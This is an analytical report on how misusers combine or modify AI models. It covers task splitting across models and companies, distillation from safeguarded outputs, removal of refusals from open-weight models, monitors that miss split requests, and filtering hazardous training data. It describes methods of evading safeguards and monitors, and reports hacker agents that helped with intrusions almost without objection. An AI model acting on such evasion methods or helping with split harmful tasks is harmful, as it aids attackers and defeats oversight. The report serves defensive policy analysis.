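None of the experiments tested a pair like Ash and Birch, which answer freely but lack knowledge of different subjects. Getting answers from such a pair would be easier, because a misuser wouldn't have to disguise anything. Combining the answers could be harder, because whoever does it has to understand both subjects well enough to notice mistakes. A model can work from text pasted into the conversation, so one model's answer can sometimes fill another's gap directly. People seem to be worse at using answers this way. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices who could consult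 several models often scored below the best model working alone.

### Training on harmless answers

A misuser can also combine two models before using either for harm, by fine-tuning one on the other's answers, which is a small-scale form of distillation. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained open-weight models on a safeguarded Claude model's answers to harmless chemistry questions, then tested the trained models on eight tasks about chemical weapons. A misuser can use such a trained model alone, whereas the pairs that Jones and colleagues studied had to be used together.

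Their measure is the share of a gap that the training closes. Let *m* be a model's score on the harmful tasks. *W* is the weak model before training, *F* is the same model after it, and *S* is the strong model with its safeguards defeated. The share recovered is

(*m*(*F*) − *m*(*W*)) / (*m*(*S*) − *m*(*W*))

If the weak model scores 20, the strong model scores 70, and the weak model scores 40 after training, the share is (40 − 20) / (70 − 20), or 40%. A score of 80 after training would give 120%, which is possible if the training answers came from something better than *S*. The share would be negative if training made the model worse.

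The best result with the original method was 38.8%, for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Training the same model on chemistry textbooks, or on its own answers, did much less, so the strong model's answers added something that public material did not. When the answers came from the newer Claude Opus 4, the share rose to 71.1%, still measured against the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A strict model can therefore raise the risk from another developer's open-weight model, and by more with each new generation.

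In one comparison, answers from the closest harmless branch of chemistry recovered 33.7% of the gap, while answers from more distant sciences recovered between 7% and 17%. This suggests that the open-weight model was learning chemistry and not just copying a polished style. It also suggests that developers would need to restrict only the neighbouring subjects, although these have many legitimate users.

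Training on openly harmful answers recovered 50.9% of the gap, so safeguards that limited a misuser to harmless answers still removed about a third of the benefit. However, harmless answers from Opus 4 worked better than harmful ones from its less capable predecessor. Kaunismaa and colleagues also tested a system whose classifiers refused 99.92% of their original harmless questions. After they changed the questions, the system's answers worked about as well as those of an unguarded model.

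The 38.8% figure depends on how the answers are scored, and it does not mean the model provided 38.8% of what a weapon requires. The same model recovered 61.5% when scored by a cruder count of technical keywords. Kaunismaa and colleagues trusted the lower figure more because their preferred method caught 50.9% of the mistakes they planted in good answers, while the keyword count caught 10.5%. One wrong step can also ruin a chemical procedure that is otherwise much improved. Nobody carried out the instructions, and a misuser would still need the materials and the practical skill.

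### What misusers do in practice

Criminals already use task splitting. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published by Cisco's security research group Talos in August 2026, draws on records that hackers accidentally left exposed online, including their requests to Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Cursor. It reports that spreading risky work over several sessions and files was an effective way around the models' safeguards. One toolkit, Hephaestus, divided its campaigns among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which had the full objective. Its operators broke into a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia, and the researchers found almost no sign that a model had objected.

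The hackers often had no need to split tasks, because most got what they wanted without any sophisticated technique, sometimes just by claiming to have permission. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) quotes Nick Biasini of Cisco, who had hoped for more protection but accepts that models must also serve legitimate security researchers. The records cover only hackers careless enough to expose them, and more careful hackers may well split tasks more often.

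Cisco Talos also describes a Spanish-speaking hacker who, after a model pushed back, switched to one without safeguards and finished the job quickly. This resembles Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 in July, but for a criminal purpose.

The Talos cases mostly show people dividing work among one company's tools, but other reports show people dividing it between companies. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes an unskilled, Russian-speaking criminal who used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries in early 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, one tool planned the attacks and wrote code, and another helped the criminal move through networks already breached. When a plan failed, the criminal struggled to adapt it. Talos likewise found that novices assembled working tools they couldn't improve,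 while experts built far more.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company was increasingly catching groups that appeared to use several models. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), Chinese-language accounts in one case used ChatGPT to refine automated phishing that they wanted to run on DeepSeek. These groups may have used several models because different tools suited different jobs, as ordinary programmers do, rather than to avoid refusals. But the practice means that many of them already know how to combine one model's work with another's.

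### Tracking one user's requests

A filter that reads one request at a time is unlikely to catch a well-split task. Brown and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A standard filter scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on split requests. Training it on examples of both raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

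The alternative is a stateful defence, which remembers what a user has asked before. Brown and colleagues' version keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and has a model judge them together. This raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86 with their stronger judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a weaker one. A misuser can respond by hiding harmful requests among many innocent ones. Keeping the most suspicious requests instead of the most recent makes this tactic less effective, but the researchers found that the tactic still caused many more false alarms.

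False alarms matter because misusers are rare. Suppose a service has a million users, including 100 misusers, and its monitor catches 80% of misusers while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It will flag 80 misusers and about 10,000 innocent people. The company could review those accounts by hand, but it could hardly close them all.

Monitors have improved since. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitoring arrangements on about 6,200 simulated conversations between users and AI agents. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on split tasks, but their timing was poor. Pramod and colleagues counted an alarm as well timed only if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal, and on split tasks every monitor often missed that interval. A badly timed alarm either interrupts work that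 still looks innocent or comes too late to prevent harm such as data theft.

### Why no company sees the whole task

All of these monitors assume that one company can connect the requests. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, examined what happens when it can't. Three accounts might ask a service for parts A, B and C of a harmful task. They could belong to three strangers with ordinary purposes, or to one misuser who puts the answers together elsewhere. The service's records are identical in both cases, so any rule based on them must treat the strangers and the misuser alike.

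Account history may still help a service detect misuse. If ordinary customers who need such parts return under familiar accounts while the misuser keeps opening new ones, the service can be wary of new accounts. This fails if many ordinary customers are also new, or if the misuser can keep trying and learn from which requests get through.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of help. They allowed a defence to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Each of the ten defences either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the misuser. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, the misuser succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and every time by the second. Sun and colleagues conclude that a service needs something more than its own records, such as reliable proof of identity, a cost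 for opening new accounts, or control over how people use the answers.

They studied a single service, but using several companies gives a misuser the same advantage with less trouble. Suppose each company's monitor raises an alarm once it has seen four of a task's six suspicious parts. If the misuser sends two parts to each of three companies, no alarm sounds, even if every company identifies its customers perfectly. The misuser can also run an open-weight model on their own computer to split the task and join the answers, so the companies need not see the harmful purpose. In this case, a wider choice of capable models helps the misuser, who can show each developer a smaller part of the task.

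### Sharing signals between companies

Companies could partly reconstruct a user's activity across several models by telling each other what they see. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to do this. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as suspected misusers, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use it only for listed safety and security purposes.

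Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that companies used the arrangement in its first year to share security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures. This should help with weaknesses that several models have in common, since one company can fix a flaw that another has found. Split tasks are harder to address because each request looks ordinary. Neither document describes a way to connect one person's requests across several companies.

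Companies can sometimes connect cases of misuse afterwards. Axios reported in 2025 that OpenAI had read one of Anthropic's public reports and recognised a misuser it had already banned. Each company had seen part of the activity, and OpenAI made the match only after both had judged their own part suspicious.

Sharing more would have drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will hold back if they fear legal liability, regulatory penalties or the loss of a competitive advantage, and says its members had to design their exchange to comply with antitrust law. Companies will also share less if sharing a report triggers a duty to notify a regulator. Too much information is also a problem, because staff can't act on large numbers of reports that lack context.

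Privacy is the most obvious obstacle to comparing requests across services. Users' requests contain medical, commercial and personal details, and regulations can stop even services within one organisation from sharing the raw text. *BinaryShield* (2025) proposes a partial remedy, in which a service converts a suspicious prompt into a short code that others can compare with their own but can't turn back into the original text. The method is designed for prompt injection, in which someone plants malicious instructions in text that a model will read. It suits attacks that recur in similar words, but it is much less suited to detecting a harmful task split into harmless-looking questions, because a code that matched one of those questions would also match the questions of many innocent people.

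Wrongly flagging a customer would do more harm if companies shared their flags. If three companies each wrongly flag a different 1% of their common customers and act on each other's flags, 3% of those customers lose access to all three. Now, a biologist whom one company misjudges can turn to another, which is a benefit of having several models with different limits. Companies could reduce the harm by sharing only evidence that a person has reviewed and by letting customers appeal, but both would be slower than an automatic exchange.

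An exchange would cover only the developers that join it, however much they share. The Forum's participant list doesn't include SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok 4.5, or any Chinese developer. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies. Developers of open-weight models have less to contribute, because they receive no record of what people ask copies running on private computers.

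## Whether limits in open-weight models survive modification

Once someone downloads an open-weight model, its only remaining limits are in the weights, which the user can change. How much the model helps a misuser therefore depends on what it will do after a skilled person has modified it. That depends largely on whether the model withholds hazardous knowledge or never learned it.

### Removing refusals

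A model's training to refuse harmful requests is cheap to undo. In 2023, researchers removed the safety training of a commercial model by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for no more than a few dollars. Another team spent less than $200 on an open model with 70 billion parameters and cut its refusal rate to about 1%. People can also remove refusals by editing the weights directly, without further training. Modified copies are published on the same sites that host the originals, so someone who wants to misuse a model doesn't need the skill to modify it.

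In a pilot test published in July 2026, counter-terrorism researchers asked 27 models for help with terrorist activity, making each request only once, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. The models refused outright 57% of the time. Two of the models were copies with their refusals removed, included as a worst case, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The original developers' decisions about what to refuse had almost no effect on these two. Compliance doesn't guarantee useful help, though, because removing refusals can damage a model's other abilities.

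Size offers some protection, since no ordinary home computer can run a model as large as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 when compressed, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. However, researchers have already removed refusals from an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters. If a company in a permissive country offered a model of this size online with its refusals removed, anyone with an account could use it.

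Refusals are easy to remove because safety training seems to change a model only superficially. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay in place, and that a little more training revives them. Methods designed to resist this have done only slightly better. The paper reports that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undo them. Each step adjusts the model's weights slightly, based on a small batch of text.

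Users can even remove such limits by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material and leaves the rest alone. When they fine-tuned the protected model on general encyclopaedia text, the protection quickly failed. A firm that fine-tuned the model on its own documents could remove the protection without noticing.

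Differences in refusal between open-weight models therefore protect the public only from people who use the models as released. If the hypothetical Cedar and Dogwood were open-weight models, anyone could remove their refusals, and the strict one would become as helpful as the lax one. Ash never learned virology, so removing its refusals would not give it that knowledge.

### Models that never learned the subject

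*Deep Ignorance* tests how long a gap like Ash's would last. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without most of the biology that could be relevant to weapons.

The filter first searched every document for terms from a list, and about 92% of documents passed without further checks. A small classifier could then read the rest and keep the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the search had flagged, including a good deal of ordinary science.

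O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with the biology questions from the Center for AI Safety's WMDP test. On the standard version, a model that always chose the longest of the four answers would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a second, harder version, the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no measurable loss of general knowledge outside biology.

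The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on specialist biology text for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The models recovered some of the knowledge but still performed well below the unfiltered model. Filtering held up more than ten times as long as the best methods that developers apply after training, and fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't weaken it.

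Three hundred million tokens is a small amount of training, about one part in 1,800 of the 550 billion tokens on which the models first trained. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run several thousand more at little extra cost.

O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be the greater obstacle. The Center for AI Safety reported spending more than $200,000 on its collections of text and test questions, which are fairly harmless stand-ins for hazardous material. A misuser would need material that was both hazardous and correct, and might need an expert to recognise it. O'Brien and colleagues don't know how much effort this would take or how well the result would work. The obstacle may be shrinking, since Kaunismaa and colleagues found in chemistry that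 a misuser can get part of the training text from a stronger model's harmless answers.

The experiment has other limitations. The models handled only text, were not trained as assistants and were weaker than other open models of their size. The multiple-choice questions measured whether a model recognises facts, not whether it can help a person carry out a project. A more skilled team might also have restored knowledge where these attempts failed.

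Filtering also seems to work better for some kinds of limit than others. Two other teams removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can remove precise scientific facts because they come from a small number of documents, while rudeness or willingness to help with a crime needs no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost any text. If they are right, filtering could limit help with pathogens but would do little about fraud or propaganda, which require only good writing.

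### Supplying the missing text

A model trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when the question included the relevant summary. Circuit breaking reduced this weakness by making the models worse at using the summaries. However, none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning followed by questions that included the summary.

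In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues thought that supplying a filtered model with text would add little risk, because a person who could find the right text could read it without the model. The later trial by Zhang and colleagues gives a reason to doubt this, because novices without AI often couldn't find or use public information. A filtered model with good general scientific knowledge might still help a person use it.

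Filtering should therefore protect best where the missing text is hard to find. It is easy to supply a method that a single paper describes in full, but not one that is scattered across dozens of old articles or was never written down. Web search weakens this protection, because a model that can run its own searches may collect scattered material faster than a novice could.

Developers of closed models can make use of the same weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could offer everyone a filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive science only for trusted users. This would serve some of the same purposes as the switchable modules that Roland and colleagues built, but the knowledge would stay outside the model. It can't work with an open-weight model, because the user decides what to connect the model to.

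### Filtering word by word

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. In one method, the model could read an unwanted token but didn't learn to predict it. In the other, they replaced the token with a blank marker.

In one study, researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. These were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and tried to remove medical ability without harming ability in biology. Filtering individual tokens from the training data removed as much medical ability as filtering whole documents, and did less damage to ability in biology.

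The headline result is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown". To calculate it, the researchers took a filtered model and measured how well it predicted medical text. They then estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict that text equally well:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to match it on medicine

For the largest models, replacing unwanted tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for filtering whole documents. A slowdown of 7,000 means that a filtered model trained for 7,000 hours knows about as much medicine as a much smaller unfiltered model trained for one hour.

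The filtered models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their answers to ordinary health questions were about a tenth as likely to be correct as an unfiltered model's, and some were nonsense stated confidently.

The 7,000 figure describes how little medicine the model learned, not how much training it would take to restore that knowledge, which is what a misuser with the weights would care about. Rathi and Radford tested that separately by fine-tuning the models on medical papers until they matched an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much text as a model that had learned medicine and then gone through unlearning, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much.

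That last ratio is far below the more than tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered whole documents. The two studies can't be compared directly, because they covered different subjects, tested filtering against different methods and measured recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues measured how much of the knowledge a fixed amount of fine-tuning restored, while Rathi and Radford measured how much fine-tuning it took to restore all of it. Both found that filtering was harder to undo than the alternatives, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

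### Why small models are weak evidence

The largest model that Rathi and Radford trained has about 1,500 times fewer parameters than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the models in *Deep Ignorance* have about 400 times fewer. Encouragingly, the slowdown and the advantage of filtering over unlearning both grew with each increase in model size. Roland and colleagues saw a similar trend with their removable modules.

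Less encouragingly, larger models in the fine-tuning tests needed less medical text to catch up, as a share of their original training. This was true of both filtered models and those that had gone through unlearning.

Rathi and Radford also warn that the main trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a subject from the few passages that slip through a filter or from a handful of examples in a prompt. Even their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and filtering became much less effective when they deliberately added errors. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but the model then loses more knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

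They see a partial safeguard even if the trend reverses. A model that has to work out a forbidden subject from limited information must reason about it at length, which gives a monitor more text in which to spot the problem. This is an advantage for closed models, but someone misusing an open-weight model at home would be running it without a monitor.

### Reasoning back to the missing knowledge

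Critics of filtering raise the related objection that a model with broad knowledge of chemistry, physics and biology might work out the missing facts for itself, even if its training data contained no hazardous passages. A developer could prevent that only by removing the general science too, which would make the model useless for most legitimate scientific work.

One reply is that language models have been poor at this kind of original reasoning. That argument was more persuasive in 2025 than it is now, and it weakens with each more capable generation of models. The filtering experiments can't settle whether a much larger model could reconstruct a missing subject, because they used models of a few billion parameters, which reason too poorly to do it.

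The objection probably applies more to some subjects than others. Nobody can deduce from general chemistry which of two similar drugs will work better in children. That takes a trial, and a model that has never seen the result can only guess. Much of experimental biology is like this. By contrast, a flaw in a computer program can be found by reading the code carefully, so a model that understands programming has much of what it needs to find one.

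If a project depends on ten missing facts and a model infers each one correctly 80% of the time, it gets all ten right 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 95%, it gets all ten right 60% of the time. A moderate improvement in reasoning can therefore undo much of a filter's benefit. The chance of success is higher in software, where the model can usually test each guess and correct its mistakes.

### O'Brien's change of emphasis

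By autumn 2026 Kyle O'Brien, who led the training work for *Deep Ignorance*, thought the paper had given too favourable a picture of filtering, though none of its results had changed. *Deep Ignorance* had reported that filtered models could use text supplied to them and that every defence failed against the combined method, but it presented filtering mainly as a success. O'Brien wished it had stressed that filtering is not enough when anyone can retrain the model or give it the missing text.

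He raised his estimate of how much a model can help someone who already has the material. In the summer of 2025, models gave little obvious help beyond a search engine, so he didn't think it mattered much if a misuser could supply the text. A year later, Claude agents were running his experiments and helping him enormously, even though he already knew how to write the code. By the same reasoning, a misuser who has all the relevant papers could still gain a great deal from a capable model.

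O'Brien thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but will fail as models improve. He thinks a lasting solution would be an open-weight model that can neither learn hazardous material nor reason about it when a user supplies it. Nobody knows how to build one, and he urges developers to fund the research now. Such a model also couldn't help virologists who study dangerous viruses, because it couldn't reason about papers on those viruses.

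His argument is strongest for people who can gather good material and know how to train or run a large model. A casual misuser who downloads a filtered model and asks it questions will still get poor answers. That protection would weaken if someone published a retrained copy, as people already do with stripped models. But retraining a model takes more work and better material than stripping one. Filtering may therefore delay the spread of a hazardous ability even when it can't prevent it.

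### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot tried to limit a hazardous ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large open-weight model. It released the model through its own apps and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. ITHome reported that the weights were available on 5 November.

K3.1 Pro extends an earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint evaluation of K3 by the British and American government institutes that test AI models. K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The safeguards in Moonshot's hosted version didn't stop the model from trying to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw.

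The model's hacking ability kept rising as Moonshot continued to train it, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises the company's explanation that some of the skill came from security material in the general training text and some from security exercises in reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept the general programming tasks.

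To measure the effect, Moonshot trained another version without the cuts and gave both its internal test. The tasks involved exploiting recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, and a model had three attempts at each. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports the results for both versions. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) adds scores for K3 and a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. ITHome gives a score for Z.AI's GLM-5.3.

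| Model | Score on Moonshot's internal exploit test |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. All five scores exactly fit a test of 21 tasks, with 19, 18, 17, 12 and 7 solved. If the test is that small, the cuts lowered the model's total by two tasks, a difference that could easily be luck.

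Moonshot didn't filter from the start, so the modest effect doesn't show that filtering fails in large models. K3.1 Pro was built on K3, and the cuts Maier describes affected only the later training, so the model presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking. The result also fits the earlier point about subjects. Hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept, whereas the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* lacked specific facts about biology.

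Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, the company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. ITHome's table of results supports the comparison. On ExploitBench, another hacking test, K3.1 Pro scored 74.7%, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 83.0%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 91.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 100%.

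The rule tests marginal risk, but its baseline is questionable because the closed models keep their safeguards, while anyone can remove K3.1 Pro's. Suppose the best closed model would score 100 without safeguards but, with them, gives a misuser only 10 points' worth of help, and the best open model gives 55. A new open model that gives 75 would still be well behind the frontier, but it would raise the most help a misuser can get from 55 to 75.

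A better baseline would be the other open-weight models, though the evidence there is mixed. The released K3.1 Pro scored lower on the internal test than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, so someone who wanted exploits already had a slightly better option. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than DeepSeek's model, so Moonshot may have kept its model from becoming the strongest open one on that test. But a hacking campaign also needs an agent that can do long sequences of ordinary computer work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% and DeepSeek's model 42.3%.

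Moonshot also justifies releasing the weights by arguing that open models let more organisations inspect and repair their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after its break-in supports this, but attackers benefit from the same skill, so the benefit to defenders isn't evidence that the cuts were large enough.

The published scores and the rankings released with the weights do not establish whether fine-tuning can restore what Moonshot removed. ITHome reported that K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, which is based on more than 17,500 real working sessions. That result is evidence of general usefulness, not of resistance to tampering.

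Restoration would matter less here than in *Deep Ignorance*. A misuser who recovered everything the cuts removed would raise the model's test score by about 9.5 points, from 81% to 90.5%. Training that goes beyond restoration is a larger worry. The version without the cuts reached 90.5% with skill it had picked up as a by-product of general training, so a team that trained K3.1 Pro specifically to hack might push it higher.

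Before release, a developer could test whether a model's limits survive modification by giving a skilled team a fixed budget to retrain it, then publish the result. This would follow the framework by Tse and colleagues, which recommends measuring the most help a modified model can give. In July 2026, the counter-terrorism researchers who ran the pilot test knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published results from even the simpler test of whether the model's refusals could be removed.

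## How quickly other models catch up, and whether their limits follow

A strict limit on a closed model keeps help from misusers only until they can get it elsewhere. That often happens when someone publishes the weights of a comparable model, because users can easily remove an open-weight model's refusals. In 2026 the wait has usually been two to seven months, depending on the field and on who measures it.

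### Why separately built models become alike

Separately developed models tend to reach similar abilities within months of each other, a pattern called capability convergence. This happens partly because developers train on much the same public web pages, scientific papers and code. They also read each other's research, so a method one laboratory publishes soon appears in other laboratories' models. Open weights speed up convergence because competitors can build on the finished model.

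Hazardous abilities can develop alongside ordinary ones. The hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro rose steeply even though Moonshot had trimmed its training data. Colville, an analyst at the research institute ASPI, reports that the company attributes the rise to better general coding data. Companies competing to build the best programming assistant may therefore end up with models of similar hacking ability without intending to.

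Distillation narrows the gap further, because training a model on a stronger model's answers is usually much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers from scratch.

Public tests can make models look more alike than they are. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares five models. All five scored between 90% and 96% on GPQA, a public set of graduate-level science questions. On PortBench, CAISI's own private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, scores ranged from 42% for GLM-5.2 to 80% for Claude Mythos Preview. GPQA is nearly too easy to separate such models, and developers may have unintentionally trained on its questions.

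### Similar scores and similar mistakes

Two models can get the same score but miss different questions. Suppose each answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. At least one of them will be right on about 96 questions if their mistakes are unrelated, but on only 80 if they miss the same questions. A misuser can replace one model with another of similar ability, but gains less from consulting both if they make similar mistakes.

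*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. It used one collection of 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions and another of 349 models answering 12,032. In the first, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. In the second, where most questions had ten options, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guessing.

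Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and designs differed. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Counting companies can therefore overstate the variety of models on the market.

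Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better indicator of variety than the developer's name. They compared the text that 38 models produced by compressing it, as a computer does when it makes a zip file. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed size of text *x*, the distance between texts *x* and *y* is

(*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

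where *xy* is the two texts joined together. If each text compresses to 100 kilobytes and the two together to 120, they have a lot in common and the distance is 0.2. If the two together need 190, the distance is 0.9. Tieman and Markou then corrected for how often each character occurs, by making the same comparison with scrambled copies of the texts.

They used the corrected distances to predict which pairs of models would make the same mistakes on ten other tests. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs with the most similar text averaged 0.167 and the least similar pairs averaged 0.086. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers, a more common measure, hardly predicted shared mistakes. The association with compression distance was modest but had the same direction on all ten tests. Even the least similar pairs shared more mistakes than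 expected by chance.

The pattern also appears outside general knowledge tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range between human forecasters. These models are old now, but Kim and colleagues' result gives no reason to expect more accurate models to differ more.

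Shared mistakes hinder a misuser less if the misuser can check the answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models a legal test. The best model scored 90.5%, and a majority vote of all 15 scored only 84.3%, because models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Yet 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Someone who could test every answer, as a hacker often can, would get close to 98.4%. Someone who could only count votes, as is often true of a novice in biology, would do better to ask the best model alone.

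All four studies measured mistaken answers, not jailbreaks. Models can share many mistakes and still differ greatly in what they refuse, as the four flagship models in FAR.AI's tests did.

### How far open-weight models trail

The lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that does as well. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated it for general ability by counting back from the day a developer published an open model's weights to the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as high. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights appeared on 4 November, but 93 days behind by 3 December because no better open model had followed. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in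 May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. In July 2026 it matched two open models with earlier closed models that performed about as well on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released during most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as a closed model from February 2026, but only as well on the networks as one from November 2025.

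The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of the comparable Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though that last model did not get as far. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be a little shorter.

Later that month AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, before Moonshot published its weights. One test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches between triggering a flaw and taking full control of the program, so it can score fairly well without completing an attack.

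| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks with full code execution, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, of 32, in a simulated network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 was better than any earlier open-weight model but never reached full code execution, the stage at which an attacker can run any program on the target. UK AISI and CAISI report that K3 finished the network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it six and seven times. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in. The institutes had switched off the American models' external filters, so the table compares what the models can do, and the public can get less than that from the American models.

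AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. By the end of August, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 had come close on at least one measure. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic sells a competing product and had an interest in raising the alarm, but CAISI's estimate, published on 17 September, also put GLM-5.3 only about four months behind the American frontier.

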